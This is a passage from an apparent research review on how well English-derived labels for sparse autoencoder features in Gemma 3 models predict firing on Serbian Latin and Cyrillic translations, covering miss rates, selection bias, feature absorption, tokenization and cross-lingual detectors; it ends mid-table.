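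Feature 4327 in layer 40, for example, has the label "Olympic athletes", and one of the 300 sentences is about Maciej Krezel, a visually impaired skier from Poland. The feature fires on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so this feature and sentence are a pair in the pool. The feature also fires on the Serbian sentence in Latin letters but not in Cyrillic, so the pair counts as a miss only for Cyrillic. Of the 2,143 pairs in layer 40, about 556 (25.9%) are misses for Cyrillic.

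Individual misses occur in both scripts. Another feature at layer 40, labelled "diseases and conditions", fires on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about infectious diseases and dangerous animals but not on the Latin version.

### Miss rates by layer

These are the results for the Claude Sonnet labels, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The Serbian column averages the two scripts.

| Layer | Serbian | Russian original | English paraphrase | Cyrillic misses divided by Latin misses |
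|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.0% (15.8–28.2) | 16.6% (12.5–22.0) | 14.8% (12.4–18.6) | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) |
| 31 | 21.5% (19.4–24.1) | 13.7% (11.4–16.6) | 9.2% (7.0–11.7) | 1.11 (1.01–1.20) |
| 40 | 24.1% (21.8–26.5) | 15.6% (14.0–17.3) | 9.1% (7.7–10.5) | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| 53 | 30.1% (26.6–33.8) | 15.4% (13.3–17.6) | 7.3% (5.8–9.0) | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) |

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on 10,000 random redraws of the data. Karne redrew whole features instead of single pairs, because pairs with the same feature tend to succeed or fail together. For the last layer tested in the smallest model, for example, redrawing pairs gave an interval of 50.9 to 56.7% for Serbian, while redrawing features gave a much wider one of 42.8 to 67.3%.

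The paper's abstract reports up to four times more misses in Serbian than within English, but that ratio (30.1 to 7.3) applies only to layer 53. Averaged over the four layers, the miss rate is 10.1% for English paraphrases, 15.3% for Russian originals, 22.2% for Serbian in Latin letters and 26.1% for Serbian in Cyrillic. On these averages, misses are about 2.4 times as common in Serbian as in English and 1.6 times as common as in Russian. At layer 16 the intervals for English and Serbian overlap, so there is little evidence of a difference there.

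Deeper in the network, the English miss rate falls by half, the Russian rate hardly changes and the Serbian rate rises. Most of the Serbian rise is in Cyrillic text, from 21.3% at layer 16 to 34.6% at layer 53. In Latin script, the rate rises only from 20.8% to 25.6%, and those two intervals overlap widely. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the rates at different layers describe different sets of features.

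Poor translation probably does not explain the Serbian misses, because the main comparison uses professional translations from FLORES+. The rates for the Serbian paraphrases were within one to three percentage points of the rates for those translations.

A feature that fired on everything would never miss, so the miss rates also need to be compared with those on unrelated sentences, which were 77 to 96%. Even at layer 53, the features fired on about 65% of the Cyrillic translations, compared with at most 23% of unrelated sentences, so an English-derived label in this pool is still a fairly good guide to where its feature fires in Serbian.

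The same comparison suggests that many of these features are rather broad. At layer 31, about 22 of 16,384 features fire at the end of a text, so an average feature fires on roughly one text in 730. The features in the pool fire on 4 to 23% of unrelated sentences, dozens of times as often. This is partly because the method counts pairs, so a feature that fires on 20 sentences counts 20 times as much as one that fires on only one. The miss rates therefore reflect common features more than rare, narrow ones.

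The Gemini labels gave nearly the same results. At layer 53 the miss rate was 22.3% for Latin letters and 30.3% for Cyrillic, a ratio of 1.36. The labels affect only which pairs stay in the pool, not whether a feature fires on a Serbian sentence. Agreement between the two sets shows that the result doesn't depend on which model wrote the labels, but not that either set is accurate.

The content check makes little difference at layers 31 and 53 but a larger one at layer 16, although Karne reports that it hardly matters because the intervals with and without it overlap at every layer. At layer 16, the miss rate for Serbian in Latin letters is 14.4% for all pairs and 20.8% for the pairs with content labels, so the discarded pairs must have a rate of about 12.6%. At that layer, features whose labels describe surface properties carried over to Serbian better than features whose labels describe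 content.

### How the selection affects the comparison

The test excludes features that fire only on English text, although their labels would be the most misleading for a reader working in another language. The overlap figures give a rough estimate of the share excluded. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about 12 of their 22 active features, so the test leaves out about 10 of the features that fire on the English sentence, or 45%. Some of those 10 are features for English spelling or for a particular word, and rewording alone removes about five of the 22 even within English, but the exclusion is still large. The rates of 21 to 30% cover only features that have already carried over to one foreign language, so the rate for all features with English-derived labels is probably higher.

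The selection also makes Serbian look worse relative to English and Russian. The feature is already known to fire on the English sentence that the paraphrase rewords and on the Russian original, but this is not known in advance for either Serbian version.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose no language is at a disadvantage: for any sentence, each feature has an 80% chance of working in each language, independently of the other languages, and where it works it fires on 90% of wordings. Every pair in the pool has a feature that works in both English and Russian, so the features miss 10% of the English paraphrases but 28% (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) of the Serbian sentences. If the selection had used Serbian and Russian instead, the features would miss 10% of Serbian paraphrases and 28% of English sentences. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the choice of languages used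 for selection.

Real features surely don't fire independently in each language, so the true effect of the selection is probably smaller. But the observed gap at layer 53 is only about 23 points, and the selection could account for a good part of it. In the latest version of the paper, Karne describes the cross-language gaps as upper bounds. The selection doesn't inflate the Serbian rate if that rate is applied only to features known to fire on a sentence in English and Russian. Such a feature should be expected to miss the Serbian version 21 to 30% of the time.

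The comparison between English and Russian avoids this problem because each language supplies one text for the selection and one for the test. Each test text, the English paraphrase and the Russian original, shares its language with one of the selection texts and its wording with the other. At layer 53 the features still missed 15.4% of the Russian originals and 7.3% of the English paraphrases, with a wide gap between the intervals. This is good evidence that the deeper features in this model respond more consistently to English than to Russian, even among features that fire in both.

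Repeating the experiment with Serbian included in the feature selection and English left out would measure the effect on Serbian. If features chosen that way missed English as often as the current ones miss Serbian, the gap would be due to the method. Karne has released the data and code, so this would not take much work.

### When the labelled concept is missing from the sentence

So far the label has only determined which features are in the pool. A miss means that the feature fired on some versions of a sentence but not on another. The label is wrong about the Serbian sentence only if that sentence also contains what the label describes.

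Karne reports a human check of 60 misses, 15 from each layer. The checkers judged whether the label described the feature's top-activating examples and whether the labelled concept was present in the sentence the feature missed.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label fit the top-activating examples? | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Is the labelled concept in the missed sentence? | 25 | 10 | 25 |

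The labels fitted their top examples at least partly in 92% of cases. But the concept was clearly present in only 42% of the missed sentences (95% interval 30 to 54%) and absent from another 42%.

In some of the paper's examples, a feature does not fire where its label would lead a reader to expect it to. A feature at layer 16 labelled "airport" does not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence that says Timbuktu has an airport. Another at the same layer, labelled "banking and financial institutions", does not fire on the Latin version of a sentence about the only bank on some islands.

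An earlier version of the paper lists much stranger pairs. One feature at layer 40, labelled "social media platforms", fires on the English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions of a sentence about how well tigers climb, swim and leap, but not on the Serbian Latin version. Going by the label, the feature should stay at zero in all four, so the label is already wrong in English and fits only the Serbian Latin result.

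The check therefore weakens the claim that labels fail in Serbian, though it's hard to say by how much. About 24 of every 100 pairs in the pool are misses, and if the 60 cases are typical of Serbian misses, the concept is clearly present in about 10 of those 24. The failure rate should count only pairs where the concept is present, and it is presumably absent from some of the 76 pairs without a miss too. If it is present in 80% of the 76, the labels fail in 10 of 71 relevant pairs, or 14%. If it is present in only 42% of them, as among the misses, the labels fail in 10 of 42, or 24%, which is the same as the original miss rate. Nobody has checked the pairs without a miss, and judging 60 of them in the same way would narrow this range considerably.

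A label can fit the top examples but not the sentence because the pool includes every activation above the threshold, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest activations are less accurate for weak ones. Some features may also have no common theme to describe. *DECODE* (2026) distinguishes features that activate on unrelated examples, which is a fault of the SAE, from failures of the model that writes the explanation. It notes that a user can't tell from a low score alone which of the two has occurred. Likewise, a miss on a Serbian sentence could come from either.

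Labels can also be too broad even within one language. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data, the labelling model will probably leave out the condition, and the label will still get a perfect score. The researchers had language models turn some of their labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the text on which the features fired. About half of these labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. In a more extreme case from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's label for a feature was about web development instructions, but texts that a model wrote from this label did not activate the feature. It responds to code in the programming language Dart.

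Karne's design removes part of this problem by starting with a sentence on which the feature fires and then translating it. The translation of a sentence about Dart is still about Dart, so an overly broad topic in the label can't cause a miss. If the Dart feature were instead run on a collection of Serbian texts about web development, it would miss nearly all of them, and this would look like a failure in Serbian. Karne's design could still produce misses if the feature depends on exact words, because translation changes them.

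### The same sentence in two alphabets

The comparison between Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters avoids nearly all of these difficulties. Only the alphabet differs, so a labelled concept missing from one version is also missing from the other. The feature and its label are the same too. Neither version is used in the selection, which relies on English texts in Latin letters and Russian texts in Cyrillic. Since Russian is much closer to Serbian than English is, one might expect this selection to favour the Cyrillic version.

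Features nevertheless missed the Cyrillic version more often than the Latin one at three of the four layers. At layer 53, the miss rates were 34.6% (30.7–38.6) for Cyrillic and 25.6% (22.1–29.6) for Latin, or about 482 and 357 misses in a pool of 1,392 pairs. So in at least 125 pairs, the feature fired on the Latin version but not on the Cyrillic one. A label that names only a topic can't be right about both versions in such a pair. An accurate label would also have to include the script or something that depends on it.

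At layer 31 the two scripts' separate intervals overlap, but the interval for the ratio between the scripts, 1.01 to 1.20, excludes 1. This is because Karne used the same resampled features for both scripts each time, so differences between features largely cancel out in the ratio. At layer 16 the ratio is 1.02, with no sign of a gap.

Names of people and places can't be the whole explanation for the gap, although news reports are full of them and their spelling changes with the alphabet. Karne checked this by splitting the sentences by topic, and the gap remained in science sentences, which contain fewer names. Over all four layers, the ratio was 1.18 for travel, 1.14 for science and technology, 1.23 for history and geography, 1.21 for politics and law, 1.15 for culture, and 1.14 for the remaining topics together. Every interval was above 1.

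A ratio of 1.35 is modest next to the effect of script that Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They also used FLORES+ sentences, but had a program rewrite Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters. They then identified the features that fire mainly in each version of a language. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Jaccard index between the original-script and romanised sets was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. Even removing the accents from the romanised Hindi produced a largely different set. The separation also appeared in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

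These findings are compatible with the Serbian ones because the two studies selected opposite kinds of features. Verma and colleagues looked for features tied to a single language, which may well depend on that language's usual script. Karne kept only features that fire in two languages with different scripts. The contrast suggests that Serbian, with both alphabets in ordinary use, is an easy case. It is unclear whether features for topics such as airports or diseases would miss more often in romanised Hindi.

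### Smaller models

Karne repeated the test on the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, using Gemini's labels. This table shows the earliest and latest layers tested in each model. The figures for the 27B model are for Claude Sonnet's labels.

| Model | Layer | English paraphrase | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 | 9.0% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22 | 5.9% | 49.4% | 58.2% |
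| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 15.5% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41 | 10.0% | 27.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In all three models, English paraphrases have the lowest miss rate at the last layer tested, and the gap between the scripts grows with depth. At layer 22, the 1B model's features missed 53.8% of the Serbian sentences on average, so a feature that had fired in English and Russian was slightly more likely to miss the Serbian version than to fire on it. The interval is wide, from 42.8 to 67.3%, but even its lower end is above the Serbian rates in the larger models. Karne suggests that the small model may have fewer features for Serbian content.

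At the last layer tested, the disadvantage of Cyrillic over Latin script is about the same in all three models, with a miss rate for Serbian that is higher by 8.8 percentage points in the 1B model, 9.4 in the 12B model and 9.0 in the 27B model. The ratio of the Cyrillic miss rate to the Latin one is lower in the 1B model, at 1.18 (interval 1.00 to 1.42), only because that model misses so much Serbian in either script. Larger models mainly improve at handling Serbian as a language.

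*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier and smaller study of Gemma 3 models, found a similar effect of model size. It compared the sets of features active on 30 Serbian sentences in both alphabets, but did not test any labels. The Jaccard index between the two versions of a sentence rose from 0.50 in the 270-million-parameter model to 0.65 in the 27B model. For unrelated sentences it fell from about 0.42 to 0.21, so the larger model also separated different content better. Labels from a small model are therefore likely to miss more in Serbian text than labels from the 27B model.

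### False alarms and other languages

A miss rate doesn't count false alarms, in which a feature fires on Serbian text that doesn't contain the labelled concept. The unrelated sentences give a hint of how common these are. With the Gemini labels, features at layer 53 fired on 17.6% of unrelated English sentences, 13.9% of unrelated Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 12.9% in Cyrillic, so there is no sign that features fire more indiscriminately in Serbian. But nobody read these sentences to see whether they happened to contain the labelled concept, so the figures aren't false alarm rates in any language.

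Serbian is also a rather favourable test language. It is closely related to Russian, and every feature in the pool fires in Russian. A feature that depends on vocabulary or grammar common to Slavic languages would pass the selection and carry over to Serbian, but it might not fire on the same content in Chinese or Swahili. Karne expects the pattern to extend to more distant languages and to those with less training text, but has not tested this. The label test also covers only Gemma 3 models and Neuronpedia labels. The Llama measurements compared sets of features and involved no labels.

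The counts all come from the last token, so a feature that fires only in the middle of a Serbian sentence counts as a miss. A monitor that scans every token would catch it, so the miss rates could overstate how often such a monitor would miss a feature. Differences in the final word may also add misses between languages, but they can't explain the gap between the two Serbian versions, which always end on the same word.

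## Why a feature can stay silent on a translation

When a feature fires on an English sentence but not on its Serbian translation, the model may represent the content more weakly in Serbian, the SAE may encode it with a different feature, or the feature may never have tracked what its label names. Nobody has yet traced the misses in Karne's test to their causes, but researchers can test each explanation.

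### Signals that fall below the threshold

If a Serbian sentence about volcanoes activates the "volcanoes" feature less strongly than its English equivalent does, the activation can fall below the feature's threshold, so the feature outputs zero.

Karne measured the margins by which firing features exceed their thresholds at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B. The median firing feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% drop in strength silences it. A 9% drop silences the 11.6% of firing features that are within 10% of their thresholds. If every feature lost the same share of its strength in Serbian, a loss between 9% and 40% would produce the miss rate of about 21% at that layer. The features in the test may need a larger loss, because they had already fired in two languages and probably have wider margins than average.

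A change of direction can reduce a feature's value as much as a loss of strength. Suppose the model represents volcanoes just as strongly in Serbian, but along a direction 53 degrees away from the one the encoder measures. Ignoring the bias, the feature's value again falls by about 40%, because cos 53° is about 0.6. Researchers can distinguish a change of direction from a loss of strength by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activation vectors. If a probe trained on Serbian text identifies sentences about volcanoes as reliably as an English probe does in English, the model's representation is intact.

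In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran English and Korean solutions to 40 grade-school maths problems through Gemma-2-9B and looked at 28 features at layer 20. Three features fired only on English words ("of", "the" and "to"). The other 25 fired in both languages, but typically less strongly in Korean. One of them peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean, a fall of 56%. In Gemma-3-27B, a fall of that size would silence more than half of the features firing at layer 31.

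Most features probably weaken less than this. Song and colleagues chose features that were the strongest at some token of a correct English solution but never the strongest in the matching incorrect Korean one, which favours features that are weak in Korean. The figures are also peaks over whole solutions, so they don't show how often a feature failed to activate on a particular Korean word.

To test whether the weakness mattered, the researchers added the missing strength while the model reasoned in Korean. Accuracy on 311 harder maths problems rose from 49.2% to 52.4%, or ten more correct answers, while accuracy in English was 56.9%. Boosting random features instead lowered Korean accuracy to 46.8%. In English, suppressing the chosen features reduced accuracy to 50.2%, compared with 55.1% when random features were suppressed. In Vietnamese, however, boosting random features helped slightly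 more than boosting the chosen ones, so the evidence that weakness in these particular features holds back reasoning in other languages is mixed.

The most direct check on the Serbian misses is to read each feature's value before the threshold is applied. Values just under the threshold would mean the signal is present but too weak to count. Values no higher than on unrelated Serbian sentences would rule that out. Karne reports only whether each feature fired, not these values.

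### Another feature fires instead

SAE training puts a price on every feature that fires. In the simplest version that Google DeepMind gives, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, ‖z‖₀ is the number of features that fire, and λ is the price of each. (The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use a variant that aims for a target number of features.) Because of this price, a narrow feature can displace a general one.

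Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this effect "feature absorption" and illustrate it with the word "short". An SAE could represent the word with two features, "starts with S" and "short", for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. But the decoder row for "short" can also include the "starts with S" direction. The "short" feature then gives the same reconstruction by itself, for a penalty of λ, and the "starts with S" feature stays at zero even though the word starts with S.

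In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, researchers found a feature that fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the general feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" component. Ablating the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

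Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The dictionaries in Karne's main test are fairly narrow but very sparse. Google DeepMind trained them with the Matryoshka method, which requires smaller subsets of the features to reconstruct the vector on their own. This reduces absorption, but no one has measured how much remains between languages.

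Feature splitting is a simpler way for one concept to end up in several features. At layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". An SAE could split a Serbian concept by alphabet in the same way, since the same Serbian word can be written in Latin or Cyrillic.

An SAE is more likely to learn a separate feature for a narrow concept if that concept is common in its training text. If 0.2% of the text is Serbian and one passage in a thousand is about volcanoes, only two passages in a million are Serbian passages about volcanoes. A dictionary of 16,384 features is unlikely to include a feature for them. A feature for government or sport in Serbian is more plausible, and one for volcanoes in a common language such as German is even more so. Language-specific features were also rare in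 Tiny Aya, at about 1.4% of the dictionary. Absorption therefore looks like a weak explanation for misses on rare topics in Serbian, but it could matter for the broad features that dominate the test.

Karne raises a different possibility, that a more general feature fires in place of the missing one when the model is less sure of the content. Looking at which features fire on the missed sentences would test both ideas. Chanin and colleagues' method for detecting absorption would also work here. They looked for words that a probe classified correctly although the main feature was silent, then ablated the other features to find one that carried the information. A question about the topic of a Serbian sentence could replace their spelling task.

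### Languages that the SAE hardly saw

An SAE learns its directions from samples of a model's activity, so a concept that rarely appears in the samples has little influence on training. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats poor coverage as a separate source of failure. It warns that the apparent advantage of a better SAE design can be due to better coverage instead.

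Tiny Aya is an extreme case. The training text for its SAEs contained no Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa or Zulu, although Cohere Labs counts these among the flagship languages of the model's African and West Asian variant. The team concludes that the SAEs can't represent them. Features that many languages share might still fire on Zulu text, but if a feature doesn't fire, that is poor evidence about the model, because the SAE was trained without any Zulu text.

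Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text, so Serbian should be about as rare for the SAEs as it was for the model. If Serbian's rarity causes the misses, it is therefore hard to tell whether it weakened the model's representation of Serbian, the SAE's description of that representation, or both.

Changing only the SAE's training text would help tell them apart. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares English-only and multilingual SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using the same design, settings and amount of text (2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia). The researchers used each SAE to steer the model, which means adding to its activity while it runs, to make it answer in a chosen language. In Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual SAEs gave better control over the language and better translations and summaries. The gains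 in Llama were smaller. The proposed explanation is that English-only SAEs represent the features of rarer languages weakly or lose them altogether. However, the experiment measured the model's output and did not test whether features fired on translations. Running Karne's test on both kinds of SAE would show how many misses disappear when the SAE has seen more of the language.

### Alphabets and tokens

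Gemma's tokenizer cuts Serbian into smaller pieces than English. Sentences in Karne's dataset average about 20 words in every version, but 26 tokens in English, 36 in Russian, 40 in Serbian in Latin script and 45 in Serbian in Cyrillic. A model has to combine a word's pieces to get its meaning, and it may do this less well when there are more pieces or when it has rarely seen the combination.

To test this, Karne measured whether Serbian sentences with more extra tokens in Cyrillic had less feature overlap between their two versions. Across the 300 sentences, the correlation was weak (r = −0.17), so differences in token count explain about 3% of the variation in overlap. The number of extra tokens was unrelated to the number of features that fired. Karne concludes that tokenization doesn't meaningfully drive the difference between the scripts.

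The test does not fully support this conclusion. A correlation across sentences shows whether sentences with many extra tokens do worse than sentences with few. The Cyrillic versions have 5.4 extra tokens on average, and if nearly all of them are harmed to a similar degree, most of the harm will not show up in the correlation. The overlap was also averaged over all layers and features, whereas the Cyrillic disadvantage for labelled features appears only in the deeper layers. A better test would keep the Latin spelling but force the tokenizer to split the words into as many pieces as in Cyrillic. If the misses rose to the Cyrillic level, tokenization would be the cause.

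The relationship was just as weak across the 61 languages that Cohere Labs studied (a rank correlation of −0.16). Fewer features tended to fire per token in the languages whose text the tokenizer splits most. This correlation covers only the number of features that fire.

Verma and colleagues give stronger evidence that script itself matters. Besides romanising text, they shuffled the words in each sentence, which disrupts the grammar but keeps the spelling. Shuffling changed the set of language-associated features much less than romanising did. For Chinese, Russian and other languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between the original and shuffled sets often exceeded 0.7. The larger models translated the romanised text fairly well and still had separate features for it, so poor understanding of the unusual spelling doesn't seem to explain the difference.

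They also found that the difference affects the model's output. They took the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that were associated with English only in its normal spelling and set them to their average values for Hindi. This raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on English by 50%. The same change to a random set of neurons had almost no effect.

These results concern features and neurons tied to a language, not features for topics. The Serbian misses also provide some evidence that Cyrillic letters alone don't stop a feature from firing. At layer 53, a feature labelled "male names" fires on a sentence about Edgar Veguilla and Kristoffer Schneider in Serbian Latin but not in Serbian Cyrillic. It also fires on the Russian version, which is in Cyrillic, as does every other feature in the test. A likelier cause of the misses is that Serbian words in Cyrillic are rarer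 than either Russian words in Cyrillic or Serbian words in Latin letters.

### Later layers prepare the next word

Features in the later layers may also stay silent because the model is preparing the next word in a particular language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) looked for the layers at which the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B settles on a language. The study paired translation prompts with the same content, one that the model handled well and one that it handled badly, and copied the last token's activation vector from the good prompt into the bad one, one layer at a time. At layers 15 and 16, the copied vector could switch the output to English, even if it came from a different sentence. From layer 17 onwards, it also carried the content of the sentence it came from. The model settled on a specific language other than English only around layer 24.

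Layer 24 is 71% of the way through the model, which corresponds to about layer 44 of the 62 in Gemma-3-27B. The largest rise in Serbian misses comes between layers 40 and 53, which is where we would expect it from this explanation. The match is rough because the models differ in size and Karne used plain sentences rather than translation prompts.

Differences between scripts also grow in later layers. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts with the same sentences in Latin letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation vectors of the two versions became less similar in later layers. A few attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) in those layers controlled whether the model wrote in a non-Latin script, but the study identified no similar source for Latin output. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest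 that Latin script is a kind of default inside the model. This would fit the Cyrillic disadvantage in Serbian, which is absent at layer 16 and largest at layer 53, though they did not study features for topics.

The miss rate for English paraphrases falls with depth, so a loss of information about a sentence's meaning in deeper layers isn't enough to explain why features stay silent on translations. Karne speculates that deeper layers concentrate firing on the forms of a sentence that the model has seen most. Adding a request for an English answer after each Serbian sentence would test whether the output language matters. If features in the later layers started firing again, the output language would be responsible for their silence.

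Qian and Scherrer also found a signal that the model uses but the SAE barely captures. The switch to English at layers 15 and 16 behaved like a single direction in activation space, but no set of SAE features reproduced its effect. If this can happen with a signal as basic as the output language, it could happen with a topic, so a silent feature doesn't prove that the model has lost the content.

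### Labels that were too broad from the start

A label can lead a reader to expect a feature to fire where there is no reason for it to, as in the 25 of 60 misses where Karne judged the labelled concept to be absent. For example, a layer 31 feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fires on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands. A layer 53 feature labelled "access to resources" fires on a sentence about flush toilets in the ancient cities of Harappa and Mohenjo-daro.

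These features respond to something their labels don't capture, perhaps a crisis in the news or a city's public services. The pattern may be narrower than the label suggests, or different from it. Until someone identifies the pattern, nobody can say whether the Serbian translation still contains it.

A broad label doesn't explain why a feature fires on three versions of a sentence and not on the fourth. It also doesn't seem to explain why misses increase with depth. The labelled concept was clearly present in 6 of the 15 missed sentences at layer 16, 6 at layer 31, 8 at layer 40 and 5 at layer 53, with no clear trend. The numbers are small, and Karne made all the judgements alone and could see the layer and the script.

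A researcher could confirm that a label is wrong by writing a new one from passages that activate the feature at every strength, from weak to strong, and similar passages that don't activate it. If the new label correctly predicted that the feature would fire on the English passages and not on their Serbian translations, the feature would be consistent and only the old label would be wrong.

### Why the order of the languages doesn't settle it

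Misses are rarest in English, followed by Russian, Serbian in Latin letters and Serbian in Cyrillic. Karne notes that this is also the order of how common each form is likely to be in the model's training text. Other properties of the four versions follow the same order:

| Version | Estimated share of web pages | Tokens per word | Did its language help select the features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40–45% | 1.24 | Yes |
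| Russian | 6–7% | 1.88 | Yes |
| Serbian, Latin | 0.14–0.19% | 1.98 | No |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 0.06–0.08% | 2.26 | No |

The two Serbian shares are calculated from the figure for all Serbian pages and a 2016 estimate that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. All the shares describe the public web and are only a proxy for those in Gemma's training text.

Four items have 24 possible orders, so even an irrelevant property has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the order of the miss rates. With three languages, researchers can't separate the effect of training share from those of tokenization and feature selection. Comparing the two Serbian scripts doesn't separate training share from tokenization either, because the rarer script also splits into more tokens.

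Several of the problems above may share an underlying cause, which is a language's small share of the training text. Tokenizers usually give whole-word tokens to common words, so they split words from a language that is rare in their training text into smaller pieces. The SAE is then also trained on little text in that language. So far, though, the evidence shows only an association between training share and these problems.

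Testing more languages would help, especially ones like Japanese, which is common on the web but has its own scripts, and Icelandic, which is rare but uses Latin letters. A more decisive experiment would be to keep the tokenizer fixed and train small models on different shares of Serbian, much as Harrasse and colleagues varied the share of English. If the miss rate fell as the share of Serbian rose, that would be evidence that having less Serbian in the training data causes more misses.

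### Different causes need different remedies

| Cause of the miss | Where it lies | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept more weakly | Model | A lower threshold for that language, at the risk of more false alarms |
| The concept has a somewhat different direction in that language | SAE | Retraining the SAE with more text in the language |
| A narrower or language-specific feature fires instead | SAE | Using a group of features, or training that discourages absorption |
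| The SAE saw little or no text in the language | SAE | Retraining the SAE on multilingual text |
| The script is rare or the tokenizer cuts it into many pieces | Model and its tokenizer | Converting the text to a more common script |
| Later layers specialise in the output language | Model | Reading features from the middle layers |
| The feature never tracked the labelled concept | Label | Writing a new label |

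Choosing the wrong remedy can waste a lot of work. Retraining the SAE won't help if the model itself fails to represent the content, and users can learn from a better label what a feature misses, but relabeling doesn't change when the feature activates.

For Serbian, the easiest option is to convert Cyrillic into Latin letters, which would cut the miss rate at layer 53 from about 35% to 26%. Doing the same in Hindi could increase the miss rate, because Verma and colleagues found separate features for romanised text.

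## English-labelled features used as detectors in other languages

Karne's miss rates measure how often a feature fails to fire when it should, but a useful detector must also avoid false positives. Several studies have tested both by building detectors from SAE features on English text and running them on other languages. Some single features failed almost completely. Classifiers that combine many features did better, though not in every language.

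### From a feature to a detector

The simplest detector uses one feature and flags a text if the feature's strength is above a chosen cut-off. With several features, an OR-rule flags the text if any of them fires. Logistic regression instead learns a weight wᵢ for each feature from examples that people have marked as positive or negative, and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢzᵢ))

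Such a classifier is a probe on SAE features. Its natural baseline is a probe on the raw activation vector x, because the SAE computes its features from x and can't add information that x lacks.

A common score for a detector is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. If a detector only records whether a feature fires, and the feature fires on a share h of positive texts and a share f of negative ones, then

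AUC = (1 + h − f) / 2

A feature that fires on 98% of positive texts and no negative ones therefore scores 0.99.

Because the AUC covers all cut-offs, it can be high even when a detector fails at the cut-off it uses. For example, Song and colleagues' feature peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean. If it stayed below 20 on all other Korean text, its AUC in Korean could be perfect, yet a detector with a cut-off of 40, chosen on English, would miss the Korean cases.

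### The "living room" feature

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma-2-9B's activity at the last token of each text. For the probes that used sparse autoencoder features, they picked the features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. Even in English, adding these probes to a set of standard methods slightly lowered the average score.

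For eight tasks, they trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on 300 examples of a different kind. In some tests, cartoon characters replaced historical figures. In three others, probes that had learned to recognise the phrases "living room", "social security" and "control group" in English sentences were tested in other languages. Over the eight tasks, probes on raw activations usually generalised better to the changed data than feature probes.

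The researchers examined "living room" most closely. Feature 122774, labelled "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", separated English sentences with the phrase from those without it almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). On French translations, its AUC was 0.64. The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature fired most strongly on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

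The feature's score of 0.64 means it must fire on some of the French sentences, because a feature that never fired on them would score 0.5. If it fired only on sentences with the phrase, it would have to fire on 28% of them to get that score. Other words in the sentences may activate it, since the French phrase alone doesn't.

In an earlier blog post signed Subhash and Josh, the two lead researchers describe a similar case from a larger dictionary. One feature detected "control group" in English with an AUC of 1, but did not fire on the Spanish, German or French translations. They attribute this to the SAEs being trained mostly on English text. The better results from raw activations fit that explanation, because they suggest the model still represents the phrase in the other language but the feature does not detect it.

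These tasks are a hard test of whether features work in other languages, however. Each requires detecting an exact phrase, so the English data favour a feature tied to those words over a broader one for rooms or experiments. A feature for a topic might work better across languages.

### Removing irrelevant features

A probe that uses several features could also fail in French if some of them correlate with the phrase only by coincidence in the English data, since the coincidence may not survive translation. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on the eight features that best separated the English "living room" sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the labels by relevance to the task. The table lists the features in that order, with shortened labels. The English scores come from validation data, so the first score differs slightly from the 0.99 above.

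| What the label describes | AUC in English | AUC in French |
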